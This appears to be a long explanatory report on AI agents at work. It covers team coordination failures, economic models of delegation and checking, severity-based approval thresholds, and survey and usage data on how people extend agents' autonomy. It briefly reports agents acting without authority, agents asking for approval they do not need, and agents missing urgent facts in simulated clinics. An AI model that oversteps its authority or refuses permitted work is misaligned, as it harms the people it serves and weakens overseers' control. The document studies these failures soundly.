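The clinic results show most clearly that having information isn't enough. In one scenario, Dennis Ashfold, who takes a blood thinner, calls only to move next week's blood test. His daughter calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that he has started an antibiotic, which means he needs the test today. The clinic is full, so an agent must move a routine appointment to fit him in. When Opus 5 teams missed a patient like this, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. In 57%, the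 agent handling the patient had all the facts at its last action and still didn't book the visit in time. Opus 5 teams did better with only the shared calendar and patient notes than when they could also send direct messages.

Stricter instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95% across all the clinic scenarios. One rule prohibited agents from closing an urgent call until they had booked a visit or recorded which clinician had decided against it. Another required them to book the visit before doing anything else. The coordinator reached 84%, but it didn't receive these rules.

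An agent placing a group order had almost always been sent the message with another user's request, but in a third to a half of cases it checked out before reading the message. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders, giving one lead agent sole control of the checkout helped no more than rerunning them unchanged. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 orders respected the request, compared with 46% in the unchanged reruns.

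A lead helped with the computing budget, where it had instructions to put tokens where they did the most good. But in the hardest release scenario, adding a lead without guidance cut Opus 5's score from 65% to 38%. With no lead, telling the agents which changes mattered most raised the score to 97%, although that test had only five runs. A team that appoints a lead should therefore also tell it how to choose between people's requests.

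Every, a company that sells a workplace agent called Plus One, now also calls giving each employee their own assistant "the wrong starting point" and plans shared agents with defined jobs.

### When the shared agent lets someone down

A high total can hide a user who gets nothing. In the best plan above, Omar and Rosa finish no jobs. Paliskara and colleagues measure how evenly the results are spread with the Jain index:

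*J* = (Σ *xᵢ*)² / (*n* Σ *xᵢ*²)

Here *xᵢ* is how much of the possible benefit user *i* receives, and *n* is the number of users. The index is 1 when everyone does equally well and 1/*n* when one person gets everything. With the invented weights, the best plan scores about 0.49 and the equal split about 0.64. The coordinator can therefore do an excellent job for the group without helping Rosa at all.

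That may be fair, since Rosa said she could wait. But the simulated users described their needs honestly, whereas colleagues who learn that urgent requests get the budget will soon exaggerate their urgency. A person who doesn't exaggerate would then lose out, though a private agent could at least argue her case.

Better models won't remove this problem, because people still have to set the weights, as in the formula from Yang and colleagues. The coordinator also has to read everyone's requests, which may be unacceptable if they contain medical or salary details. Even with Opus 5, it failed to honour the key request in 12% of group orders.

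### What changes when people join

Neither study included people as team members, and the gaps are unlikely to be the same size in teams that include them. On the sepsis task, the gap ranged from 1 to 59 points depending only on the model. A person on the team might run the whole program out of curiosity, or might be away on the day it failed.

The underlying failure probably does carry over, since psychologists first described it in people. It can also appear when people work after a machine. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others checked boards that a robot had apparently already marked for defects. The robot was right for three rounds, then missed five defects in the fourth. Students working alone found 4.2 of these five on average, and those checking after the robot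 found 3.3.

Both groups examined almost the entire surface of the boards, so the second group seems to have looked less attentively. The robot's marks may also have drawn their eyes away from unmarked defects. A manager who checked only whether Ines had opened a file, and for how long, could miss a similar difference in attention.

However, people don't necessarily feel less responsible when they work with an AI. In four studies reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), 1,801 people imagined that a two-member team at a bank had made a mistake and that it was unclear which member was at fault. They gave the human member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined themselves as that human. But accepting blame for an imagined mistake doesn't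 mean someone would check carefully enough to prevent a real one.

Software design may affect how much responsibility people shift to an agent. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people held discussions with an AI in three screen layouts. The participants with stronger preferences reported shifting less responsibility to the AI in the "Roundtable" layout than in the other two, while their more flexible partners reported no difference.

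People may also add variety. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents running on the same model tended to react to a shared traffic warning in the same way, which made the whole group worse off. Groups that included people did better overall. Srinivasan's nine agents were also copies of one model, so if one assumed that a colleague would test the whole program, the other eight may well have assumed it too. A person, or an agent built on a different model, might not have, but the researchers didn't test mixed teams.

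## A model of delegation when checking is costly

In the experiments, people and agents skipped checks partly because they expected someone else to notice the fault. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who has no colleagues to rely on, knows exactly how reliable the agent is and always chooses what benefits them most. This worker still sometimes skips the check, and the employer is sometimes worse off as a result.

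### Three ways to get a task done

Suppose Joel has to fix a fault on the checkout page. He can write the fix himself, release an agent's fix unchecked, or check the agent's fix before releasing it. If he finds an error, he discards the agent's fix and writes his own.

The model describes this with two numbers that the worker chooses. One is *d*, the probability of delegating, and the other is *s*, the effort put into checking what the agent delivers. Both run from 0 to 1. The chance that the task succeeds is:

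*p* = (1 − *d*) *p*ₕ + *d* *p*ₐ + *d* (1 − *p*ₐ) φ(*s*) *p*ₕ

The first term covers tasks the worker does by hand, and the second covers tasks the agent gets right. The last term covers rescues, in which the agent makes an error, the worker detects it, and the worker's own attempt succeeds. The worker's expected cost is:

cost = (1 − *d*) *C*ₕ + *d* [*C*ₐ + *C*ᵥ(*s*) + (1 − *p*ₐ) φ(*s*) *C*ₕ]

Delegating saves the cost of manual work, but the worker pays for checking and for redoing whatever turns out to be wrong. The worker and the institution (here, Joel's employer) both value the result by the same formula, with different numbers:

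value = *b* *p* − *ℓ* (1 − *p*) − *k* × cost

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *p*ₕ | Chance that the worker succeeds by hand | 0.75 |
| *p*ₐ | Chance that the agent succeeds | 0.65 |
| φ(*s*) | Chance that checking with effort *s* detects an error | 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*) |
| α | The worker's checking ability | Varies |
| *C*ₕ | Cost of doing the task by hand | 2.5 |
| *C*ₐ | Cost of running the agent | 0 |
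| *C*ᵥ(*s*) | Cost of checking with effort *s* | *s* |
| *b* | Benefit of a success | 8 for the worker, 14 for the institution |
| *ℓ* | Loss from a failure | 6 for the worker, 12 for the institution |
| *k* | Share of the worker's cost that counts | 1 for the worker, 0.3 for the institution |

Except for the manual cost, these are the default values that Huang and colleagues use for illustration. They don't come from data, and the units are arbitrary. In their version, the manual cost ranges from 0 to 5 depending on the worker's efficiency, and 2.5 is the midpoint.

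### The example worked through

If Joel writes the fix himself, it succeeds 75% of the time. Writing it himself is worth 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2.0 to him and 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 2.5 = 6.75 to his employer. If he delegates without checking, the fix succeeds 65% of the time but takes him no effort. Delegating this way is worth 3.1 to Joel and 4.9 to his employer.

When Joel catches an error, his own attempt succeeds three times out of four. A success instead of a failure is worth 14 to him (he gains 8 and avoids losing 6), so each catch is worth 0.75 × 14 = 10.5, minus 2.5 for the extra work, for a net gain of 8. The agent errs 35% of the time, so detecting every error would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8. Joel therefore chooses the checking effort *s* that maximises 2.8 φ(*s*) − *s*.

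The first bit of checking returns 5.6α per unit of effort. If α is below 1/5.6, or about 0.18, even this most productive bit isn't worth his time, so he doesn't check at all. If α is 1, he keeps checking until the return on further effort, 5.6/(1 + 2*s*)², falls to 1. This happens at an effort of about 0.68, where he catches 58% of the agent's errors.

| What Joel does | Checking effort | Success | Value to Joel | Value to the institution |
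|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | – | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates, doesn't check | 0 | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, ability 0.25 | 0.37 | 69% | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Delegates and checks, ability 0.5 | 0.67 | 76% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Delegates and checks, ability 1 | 0.68 | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Joel prefers delegation over manual work in every row, but his employer prefers it only if his checking ability is above about 0.37. Below that, his delegating leaves the institution worse off than manual work would, even though he is neither lazy nor mistaken about the agent. Their preferences differ because he counts the full 2.5 saved by avoiding manual work, while his employer counts only 0.75 of it, and because a failure instead of a success leaves the institution worse off by 26 and him by only 14.

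### Why behaviour can switch suddenly

For any given checking effort, the worker's value is linear in *d*, so if delegating a little is better than delegating nothing, delegating everything is better still. The worker therefore delegates either everything or nothing, and a tiny change that turns a small loss from delegating into a small gain moves the worker from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

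In the example so far, a change in checking ability doesn't cause such a jump, because manual work is so costly that Joel always delegates. His checking increases gradually from zero once his ability passes 0.18. A change in ability causes a sudden switch only when manual work costs less than 1.4, because unchecked delegation is then worse for the worker than manual work.

Suppose it costs 1.0. As long as Joel's checking ability is below about 0.35, he can't catch enough errors to make delegation worthwhile, so he writes every fix himself. Just above 0.35, he delegates every fix and his checking effort jumps from 0 to 0.75. This slight improvement in his ability lowers the success rate from 75% to 74% and the value to his employer from 7.2 to 7.0.

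Other small changes can do more damage. If Joel's checking ability is only 0.1 and the cost of manual work rises from just under 1.4 to just over it, he switches straight from manual work to unchecked delegation, and the institution's value drops from 7.1 to 4.9. A better agent can have the same effect. With the same checking ability and a manual cost of 1.0, Joel stops writing fixes himself when the agent's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, and the institution's value falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

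Transitions are probably more gradual in real offices. Huang and colleagues added a small penalty that grows with the square of *d*, to represent the difficulty of fitting an agent into existing work. Workers near the boundary then delegated only some of their tasks. Letting tasks vary in difficulty also made the boundaries less sharp. The region where workers delegate to the institution's detriment remained after both changes, so it is a more robust result than the sudden jumps.

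### What an employer could do about it

Requiring Joel to check more carefully helps only if he is good enough at checking. If the manual cost is 2.5 and his ability is below about 0.24, even his maximum effort leaves his employer worse off than manual work would. Requiring such a reviewer's approval slows the work and still lets too many errors through. The employer would do better to keep the task manual or give the check to someone else.

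At abilities between 0.24 and 0.37, Joel could catch enough errors but doesn't find it worth the effort. Paying him a bonus of 0.2 per unit of checking would lower the ability at which delegation starts to benefit the institution from 0.37 to about 0.33, even after the cost of the bonus. But the employer has to observe effort to pay for it. A bonus based on time spent in a file could reward the kind of inattentive looking that Cymek and colleagues seem to have found in their circuit-board experiment.

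Paying Joel for success instead can leave the employer worse off. If Joel's ability is 0.1 and the employer gives him 1 unit of its benefit from each success, he still delegates without checking, and the employer's value falls from 4.9 to 4.25.

### One radiologist's 38 cases

Huang and colleagues use an existing set of chest X-ray diagnoses to show how a hospital could estimate the model's numbers. One clinician read 38 cases both alone and with an AI's predictions. A reading counted as a success only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. Working alone, the clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases and the AI in 36.8%. The clinician with the AI succeeded in 39.5%. Based on these figures and the reading times, the model gives a value of 0.108 for the clinician's checking ability and implies that this person should work without the AI.

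The percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases. The clinician with the AI beat the AI alone by only one case, and the estimate of checking ability rests on that difference. The researchers also left out cases in which the clinician rejected a correct AI reading, because the model is built on the assumption that checking only ever catches errors. Recorded reading times were longer with the AI, and the researchers find a saving only after subtracting an estimate of the time spent on data entry. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

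An equally doubtful assumption is that the worker succeeds 75% of the time on a second attempt, whether or not the agent has just failed at the same task. Tasks that an agent fails are often harder for people too. If Joel's success rate on those tasks were 50%, the checking that produced 80% success in the table would produce only 75%, no better than working by hand.

The model also has only one worker, who both delegates and checks. In a team, Joel can save time by delegating and leave Ines to spend hers on checking, as with the "slop grenades" at Shopify.

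### Checking ability as a property of the task

In the model, α is a property of the worker and doesn't vary by task. It could also be interpreted as a property of the task, and the formulas give this some support. Ability and effort affect detection only through their product, α*s*, so a task that costs twice as much to check leads to the same decisions as an ordinary task checked by someone half as able, unless the worker reaches the limit on effort. In one extension, Huang and colleagues let the cost of checking rise from 0.5 per unit of effort for the easiest tasks to 1.5 for the hardest.

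On this reading, the model applies to the three tasks from the debugging channel. A ready-made test for double charges might give Joel an α near 1 for the bug fix. With the same experience, he might have an α of 0.1 for a memo on whether to hire an outside payment firm. If the other numbers were equal, he would delegate both. He would check the fix and release a better one than he could have written, but he would forward the memo unread. The other numbers wouldn't be equal, since choosing the wrong firm could cost the company far more than a faulty fix. But the higher stakes would only increase the company's loss, unless Joel personally had more to lose as well.

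The model also leaves out changes in checking ability over time. If Joel stops writing payment code, he may get worse at spotting its faults. A drop in his checking ability from 0.5 to 0.25 would reduce the value of delegation to his employer from 7.3 to 5.8, below the 6.75 from not delegating. He would still prefer to delegate, so his behaviour would not reveal the loss.

### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

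Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a delegator splits a task until every part can be checked. This can be understood as a way to raise α. Splitting a task takes extra work, because someone has to write a specification for each part, arrange the checks and put the results together. Tomašev and colleagues call this "delegation overhead" and advise skipping the procedure for short, predictable tasks with little at stake. But the worker and the institution can disagree about when the overhead is worthwhile. Suppose splitting a task raises Joel's checking ability from 0.1 to 1. He gains about 0.9, while his employer gains about 3.6. If the splitting takes effort equivalent to 1.0, he won't do it, although his employer would gain far more than that. A company that wants its staff to divide tasks this way may therefore have to do the dividing for them, for example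 by supplying templates and tests.

A more serious difficulty appears when all the parts pass and the whole fails. Let *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ be the chances that each of *n* parts is right after checking, and let *r* be the chance that correct parts work together. If the parts fail independently, the chance that the whole succeeds is:

*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ × *r*

If each of five parts is 98% reliable and *r* is 90% (invented figures), the whole succeeds about 81% of the time. Perfect checks on every part would raise this only to 90%.

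The double charge from three separately tested pieces of checkout code was a failure of this kind. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, describe a similar problem with permissions. A company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. A system that checks each step separately would let her do both. They argue that a sequence of actions needs its own condition, covering such things as the order of the steps, their combined risk and who performed each one.

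Splitting a task can also leave something out. If nobody creates a part for customers who pay by invoice, there will be no invoice test to reveal the omission. Every fact in the supplier memo might be correct, but the memo could still recommend the wrong firm because it omits that the firm is about to be sold.

Tomašev and colleagues include a step in which someone inspects the assembled work. When an agent has passed on part of its task, whoever gave it the task checks the agent's own contribution and the evidence that it checked the rest. They also recognise that a malicious client can break a harmful plan into innocent-looking pieces, so that the harm becomes visible only when someone combines the results. Honest mistakes can also stay hidden until then. And if the delegator split the task because the whole was too hard to check, the final inspection faces the same difficulty.

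Splitting a task therefore works best when the whole is also easy to test. For the checkout page, someone can run a complete purchase, drop the connection halfway through and count the charges, but there is no equivalent test for the strategy memo.

### Does competition reward skipping the check?

Joel's employer would like him to check more. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), the employer itself may prefer to skip the check, leaving everyone else worse off.

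They compare two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result is

*c* = *w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is the wage of an expert, *t* is how long it takes for the true outcome to show, and *S* is the expert's accumulated experience. If automation costs less than the wage, the company automates. If verification costs less than a budget *B*, it can afford to check. This produces four zones (the examples are invented):

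| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial": a bug fix with a test | "Runaway risk": a memo on payment suppliers |
| **Expensive to automate** | "Human artisan": repairing a card terminal | "Pure tacit": calming an old quarrel with a supplier |

Catalini and colleagues predict that the runaway risk zone will grow because computing power increases faster than human experience. They expect companies to use agents there anyway, because a company keeps the savings from skipping the check, while customers and others bear part of the damage when something goes wrong. A company that checked everything would have higher costs and might lose business to its rivals.

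An example shows when this would happen. Suppose a check costs $20, 2% of changes contain a serious fault, and the check catches half of these faults. Checking prevents one fault in every 100 changes, so preventing each fault costs $2,000. If a fault costs the company $5,000 in refunds and lost customers, the company will check, however fierce the competition. If it costs the company $1,000 and its customers another $4,000, skipping the check is profitable, although checking would be better overall.

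The prediction therefore depends heavily on who bears the loss from failures and how quickly they come to light. It is much more convincing for a consulting firm, which may never find out that it sold a plausible but wrong strategy, than for a shop, which will hear within days if it charges people twice. Liability rules could change the company's incentives by making it bear more of the loss. Tomašev and colleagues, who share the worry about competition, propose "safety floors", checks that nobody may skip for certain kinds of work, such as financial transactions.

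The evidence from companies is mixed. Anthropic runs automated reviews of its own code, which suggests a firm under strong competitive pressure can still find checks worth paying for. At another company, He and colleagues found thinner human review, which fits the theory better, although they saw no rise in later fixes.

Catalini and colleagues do not test their theory, and parts of the mathematics are questionable. In the formula for *c*, the cost of verification doubles if the outcome takes twice as long to show, even if the expert spends only an afternoon on the check. They justify this by counting the whole period in which someone remains liable for an undetected error. That is reasonable for an investment fund, but it overstates the cost of many ordinary checks.

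Catalini and colleagues' main measure of danger, the "measurability gap", is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. Suppose both shares are 60%, but only 40% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is then zero, even though 20% of all tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap matters, but their equation for how far agents drift from human intentions uses the gap, so it would predict no drift in this case. A company applying the idea should directly count the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

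Catalini and colleagues fill a gap in Huang's model by letting experience change. In their simplest version, people gain experience by doing the work or practising it, and lose a fixed fraction of it each year. If a team halves the time it spends on the work and doesn't replace it with practice, its experience eventually halves, and verification costs twice as much unless wages fall. A second agent can make checks much cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that an agent and a verifier with similar training will tend to miss the same errors.

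### Approval thresholds that rise with severity

If people can't check everything, they could concentrate on the actions that would do the most harm. Armesto and Kolb turn this into a rule. An agent may take an action *a* alone only if

P(*a* is authorised) ≥ θ(*R*(*a*))

where *R*(*a*) is the severity of the action and θ is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. An action is authorised if it meets four conditions: it fits the task, relies on permitted evidence, follows an approved method, and lies within the agent's authority. If the agent isn't confident enough, it asks a person or doesn't act.

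In the paper's example, an employee's meeting has moved and an agent has to rebook the trip. The agent may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It must use the current travel policy and seat data less than 15 minutes old. Within these limits, it can reserve a fare and draft a message to the traveller, because both are easy to undo. It needs approval for an international trip, however good the new itinerary is.

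The rule is stricter than it looks because all four conditions must hold at the same time. If an agent is 97% sure of each one, and the conditions are independent, it is only about 89% sure that the action is authorised.

Armesto and Kolb don't say how high the threshold should be. One answer is to ask for approval whenever the expected loss from acting alone exceeds the cost of a review. If a review costs *c* and always catches an error that would cost *L*, the threshold is 1 − *c*/*L*. For a $20 review:

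| Loss if the action is wrong | Confidence needed to act alone |
|---|---|
| $200 | 90% |
| $2,000 | 99% |
| $200,000 | 99.99% |

For actions that risk the largest losses, hardly any estimate of an agent's confidence is precise enough, because it would have to distinguish 99.99% from 99.9%. In practice, a person has to approve these actions every time. Refunding all the customers who paid twice might be one of these actions, even though each refund is small and easy to check.

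The refunds also show how splitting can defeat a severity threshold. Suppose the agent may send refunds of up to $200 on its own, but it misreads one column of the payment records and sends 50 refunds of $190. Each refund is below the limit, but the shop loses $9,500 through a single error. Armesto and Kolb's condition on whole sequences could prevent this if the shop has set a limit on the day's total.

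The threshold also assumes that the reviewer is good at finding errors. If a reviewer catches only one error in ten, the same calculation lowers the required confidence for a $2,000 loss from 99% to 90%. The agent can then act without review more often because the review is hardly worth its cost, even though the agent's actions are no safer. Huang's model points to a better response, which is to take the task back and do it by hand. A team that sets approval thresholds should therefore consider both how many errors each approver would catch and how much harm each action could do.

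Armesto and Kolb, who are executives at the agent developer Taller Technologies, haven't tested the rule, and they describe their paper as a framework and a research agenda. They propose useful measurements for a trial, including how often an agent acts without authority and how often it asks for approval it didn't need. A company would have to track both, because an agent that asked about every action would never overstep its authority but would be useless.

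## How users extend autonomy, and what a good record proves

An approval threshold is useful only if the team can estimate how often the agent gets a kind of task right. The obvious evidence is the agent's record of past results. People already give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them, but they tend to describe a growing feeling of trust, and few seem to count results.

### What Anthropic's staff delegated in 2025

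In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it (Anthropic, 2025, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*). The most capable models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so these figures describe much weaker agents than those of late 2026.

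The interviewees mostly delegated work they could check easily. One praised Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They also handed over self-contained pieces of larger projects, tasks they found boring, and low-stakes work such as throwaway research code. They kept strategy for themselves, along with design decisions that depend on taste or on knowing the organisation.

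Boredom is a riskier reason to delegate than the others, because someone bored by a task may also be too bored to check the result.

Many users started with simple tasks and moved on to harder ones. One engineer compared this to his use of Google Maps. At first he used it only on unfamiliar routes, but now he follows it even on his daily commute and trusts that it has covered all the options. But a driver who always follows the app never finds out whether another road would have been faster. Faults in a program can also be harder to notice than arriving in the wrong town, because they can stay hidden for months.

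Some engineers used Claude only on subjects they knew well enough to check its work. A security engineer described one proposal as "really smart in the dangerous way" and said an inexperienced reviewer would have missed the problem. Supervising Claude takes the same coding skills that people may lose by delegating to it, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". A few engineers therefore solve a problem by hand now and then to keep their skills.

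The survey measured delegation fairly roughly. The lowest possible answer on its questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, was "0–20%", so people who could delegate nothing gave the same answer as people who could delegate a fifth of their work. The questionnaire didn't define "fully delegate", and some respondents may have counted work that still needed a light check. It also began by asking for respondents' names, which may have discouraged them from complaining about their employer's product.

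### Newer figures

Anthropic put a similar question to a much wider group in a survey it launched in April 2026. About 9,700 Claude users estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that 33% of users chose 30–60% of their tasks, 14% chose 60–90%, and about 4% chose nearly all. Together, about half of users chose 30% or more, which is a lower threshold than the headline implies. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year, according to Anthropic (2026).

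The two surveys don't show a trend. The staff survey covered engineers and researchers at one company, while only about 30% of the Claude users worked in computing or mathematics. The questions also differed, and a person who believes that AI could do a task alone may still not dare to let it. Users with at least 15 years of work experience put the share about 10 percentage points lower than beginners did. They may know more about what can go wrong, or their work may be harder to hand over.

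Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) gives a more useful picture of ordinary workplaces, because its sample represents employed American adults, including people who rarely use AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 of them in July 2026 about ten common work tasks. One in five said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that had previously gone to a colleague or contractor. But AI usually helped with only part of a task. Even in software design, where full delegation was most common, only 10% of people who did this work left all or most of it to AI.

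The workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. Epoch AI warns against reading this as a measure of quality. The figure doesn't measure reliability either, because people who don't check an output have no reason to edit it.

### From approving each step to watching

Usage data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows what people actually let an agent do, while surveys record what they think they could delegate. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

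Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops working.

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. In his first week with an agent, Joel might review every command before it runs. He would rarely need to interrupt, because he could refuse the next step. A year later, he might let the agent run, watch what it does, and stop it if it opens the wrong part of the payment code. This can be a better use of his attention, since someone who has approved 40 harmless commands in a row may approve the next without reading it.

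At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, as judged by another Claude model.

But the rise in interruptions doesn't show that oversight was adequate. Anthropic takes it as a sign of "some form of active monitoring", which is reasonable, but nobody measured how many errors users missed. Suppose, with invented error rates, that the agent goes wrong in 6% of a new user's turns and 18% of an experienced user's, because the experienced user gives it harder work. Even if every interruption stopped a real error, the share of errors that users failed to interrupt would rise from one in six to half, while the interruption rate nearly doubled.

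Many interruptions also had nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In other cases, the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements.

Some of the change in behaviour may also come from the product's defaults and from which users stay. New users start with manual approval by default, and it takes them a while to discover the setting that changes this. People who had bad experiences with the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group among the experienced users.

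Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test and review, so the same shift may come more slowly in law or medicine, where mistakes may also be harder to reverse. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending a customer an email.

#### How often anyone has evidence of success

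Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. This fits the advice to leave goals to people, but the study describes what people habitually do and doesn't test whether another division of work would be better.

A Claude model also read the sessions and judged how each one ended. When the user seemed to have at least intermediate knowledge of the task, 91–92% of sessions at least partly succeeded, but only 28–33% counted as a "verified" success, which required full success and hard evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation. For novices, the figures were 77% and 15%. Part of the gap between the two measures exists because the first includes partial successes. Even so, if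 a team counts every session that seemed to go well, much of its record will lack hard evidence.

Nearly all these data describe one person working with one agent. In a shared channel, several people can watch the agent, so somebody may catch an error that a lone user would miss. But each person may assume that a colleague is watching, as people did on one of Google's teams. Nobody has published interruption rates for shared agents that would show which effect is larger.

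### Experiments with adjustable autonomy

Before language-model agents became common at work, researchers tested agents that raise and lower their own autonomy from moment to moment. In *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), 50 people each played a computer game in which they sorted deliveries in a simulated office with a robot that followed hand-written rules. The players were split into five groups of ten. In four groups, the robot's autonomy was fixed at none, low, moderate or high. In the fifth, the robot switched between levels.

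The switching depended on the robot's confidence, how serious a failure would be, the robot's estimate of what the person was trying to do, whether the robot or the person was better at the task, and whether the person would have to change course. The robot brought a label if it was sure which colour the player needed, and asked if it was unsure. In a pilot study, a robot with fixed high autonomy had annoyed players by bringing blue labels for green documents.

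The adaptive robot's teams scored 220 points on average, while the other groups averaged between 197 and 211. With ten people in each group, the differences weren't statistically significant, so the experiment gives only weak support for adaptive autonomy. The robot's rules are still useful to a modern team because they adjust autonomy to the situation rather than to an agent's record. A team can use the record to set the most that an agent may do alone, and temporarily lower that limit when the situation requires it. For example, an agent with permission to correct page text might still have to ask before changing the refund policy.

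Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied people who could step in while a language-model agent worked. In their first study, ten professional designers watched an agent build web pages on a shared canvas. Seeing its progress helped them spot misunderstandings early, and they wanted to join in. But the agent sometimes misread or undid their edits, and they became reluctant to intervene. The researchers then built an agent that tracked the person's edits and adjusted its plan. When twelve designers used it, they worked at the same time as the agent in about 34% of 255 turns.

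People may rarely interrupt an agent because it is doing well, or because correcting it is more trouble than it is worth. A team that treats a low interruption rate as success would take either as a reason to give the agent more autonomy.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails at a kind of task with probability *f*, each result is independent of the others, and the team detects every failure. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To see how bad the agent could be despite a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *f*:

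*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When an agent has succeeded *n* times without a failure, its record gives a 95% upper bound on its failure rate. An agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a run. After five successes, the bound is about 45%, so the agent could still be failing almost half the time, though it may be far better than that. The bound falls to about 10% after 30 successes and about 1% after 300. For runs of 30 or more, it is approximately 3/*n*.

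In the example with a $20 review, Armesto and Kolb's rule gave approval thresholds of 90%, 99% and 99.99%, rising with the loss from a mistake. If a team wants its upper bound to meet those thresholds, it needs 29, 299 and about 30,000 clean results, respectively. It could collect 29 in a month but will never collect 30,000, which is a good reason to keep requiring a person's approval for actions where a mistake would be most expensive, however well the agent does.

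#### Streaks and failures

If a team waits for a streak, as Anthropic's course suggests, the streak is weaker evidence than the formula implies, because the agent can start a new one after every failure. An agent that fails one task in five will take about ten tasks, on average, to get five successes in a row. To judge how reliable the agent is, the team needs its whole record, including the failures.

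A record doesn't have to be perfect to be convincing. An agent with one failure in 100 results has an upper bound of about 4.7% on its failure rate, roughly half the bound for an agent with 30 successes out of 30. A team that insists on a perfect record would prefer the second agent, despite having much less evidence about it.

#### Errors that nobody detects

The formula assumes that the team's checks catch every failure. If they catch only a share *c* of failures, the upper bound has to be divided by *c*. The table shows the result.

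| Clean results in a row | Checks catch every failure | Checks catch half | Checks catch one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 90% | No useful bound |
| 30 | 10% | 19% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 30% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |

If checks catch only one failure in ten, 300 clean results are no stronger evidence than 30 clean results with perfect checks. For the strategy memo on payment suppliers, checks may catch almost no failures in the first year, so the record would look clean whether the advice was good or bad.

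The share can also fall without anyone noticing. As the agent's record grows, reviewers relax, and their skills may fade in the way Anthropic's engineers feared. Each new clean result is then weaker evidence that the agent's work is sound.

#### Results that repeat each other

The results are often not independent either. Suppose the agent makes 30 successful corrections to page text, five on each of six pages, and all the corrections to a page succeed or fail together because they rely on the same template. The team has then seen only six independent results, so its upper bound on the failure rate is about 39% instead of 10%.

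#### Harder tasks

A clean record also covers only the tasks people chose to hand over. Anthropic noted in a January 2026 report on how people use Claude that users bring it work they are more confident it can do. If 27 of an agent's 30 successes were easy fixes and three were hard ones, the upper bound on its failure rate for hard fixes is 63%, because only three results involve hard fixes. The team would need to sort its record by difficulty before using it to decide whether to hand over harder work.

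#### A new model or a new person

When the model behind an agent changes, the old record describes a different agent. If the old model had 300 clean results and the new one has ten, the bound based on the new results alone is about 26%. The old results are still some evidence, since companies usually release a new model because it does better on their tests. But a model that does better on average can be worse at the one task a team cares about.

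Collecting a fresh record for each new model may take too long. A team that makes ten payment changes a week needs 30 weeks to collect 300 results, and Anthropic alone published reports on new models in April, May and June 2026. A faster method, which Anthropic advises, is to have the new model attempt saved tasks with known results before it takes over. This works well for bug fixes with tests but badly for work that a person would have to judge again.

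An agent's record can also depend on who gave the instructions. Among the sessions Anthropic studied that ran into trouble, 15% still ended in verified success when the user seemed to be an expert on the task, compared with 4% when the user seemed to be a novice. The comparison accounted for the kind of work and its estimated value, but experts may differ from novices in other ways.

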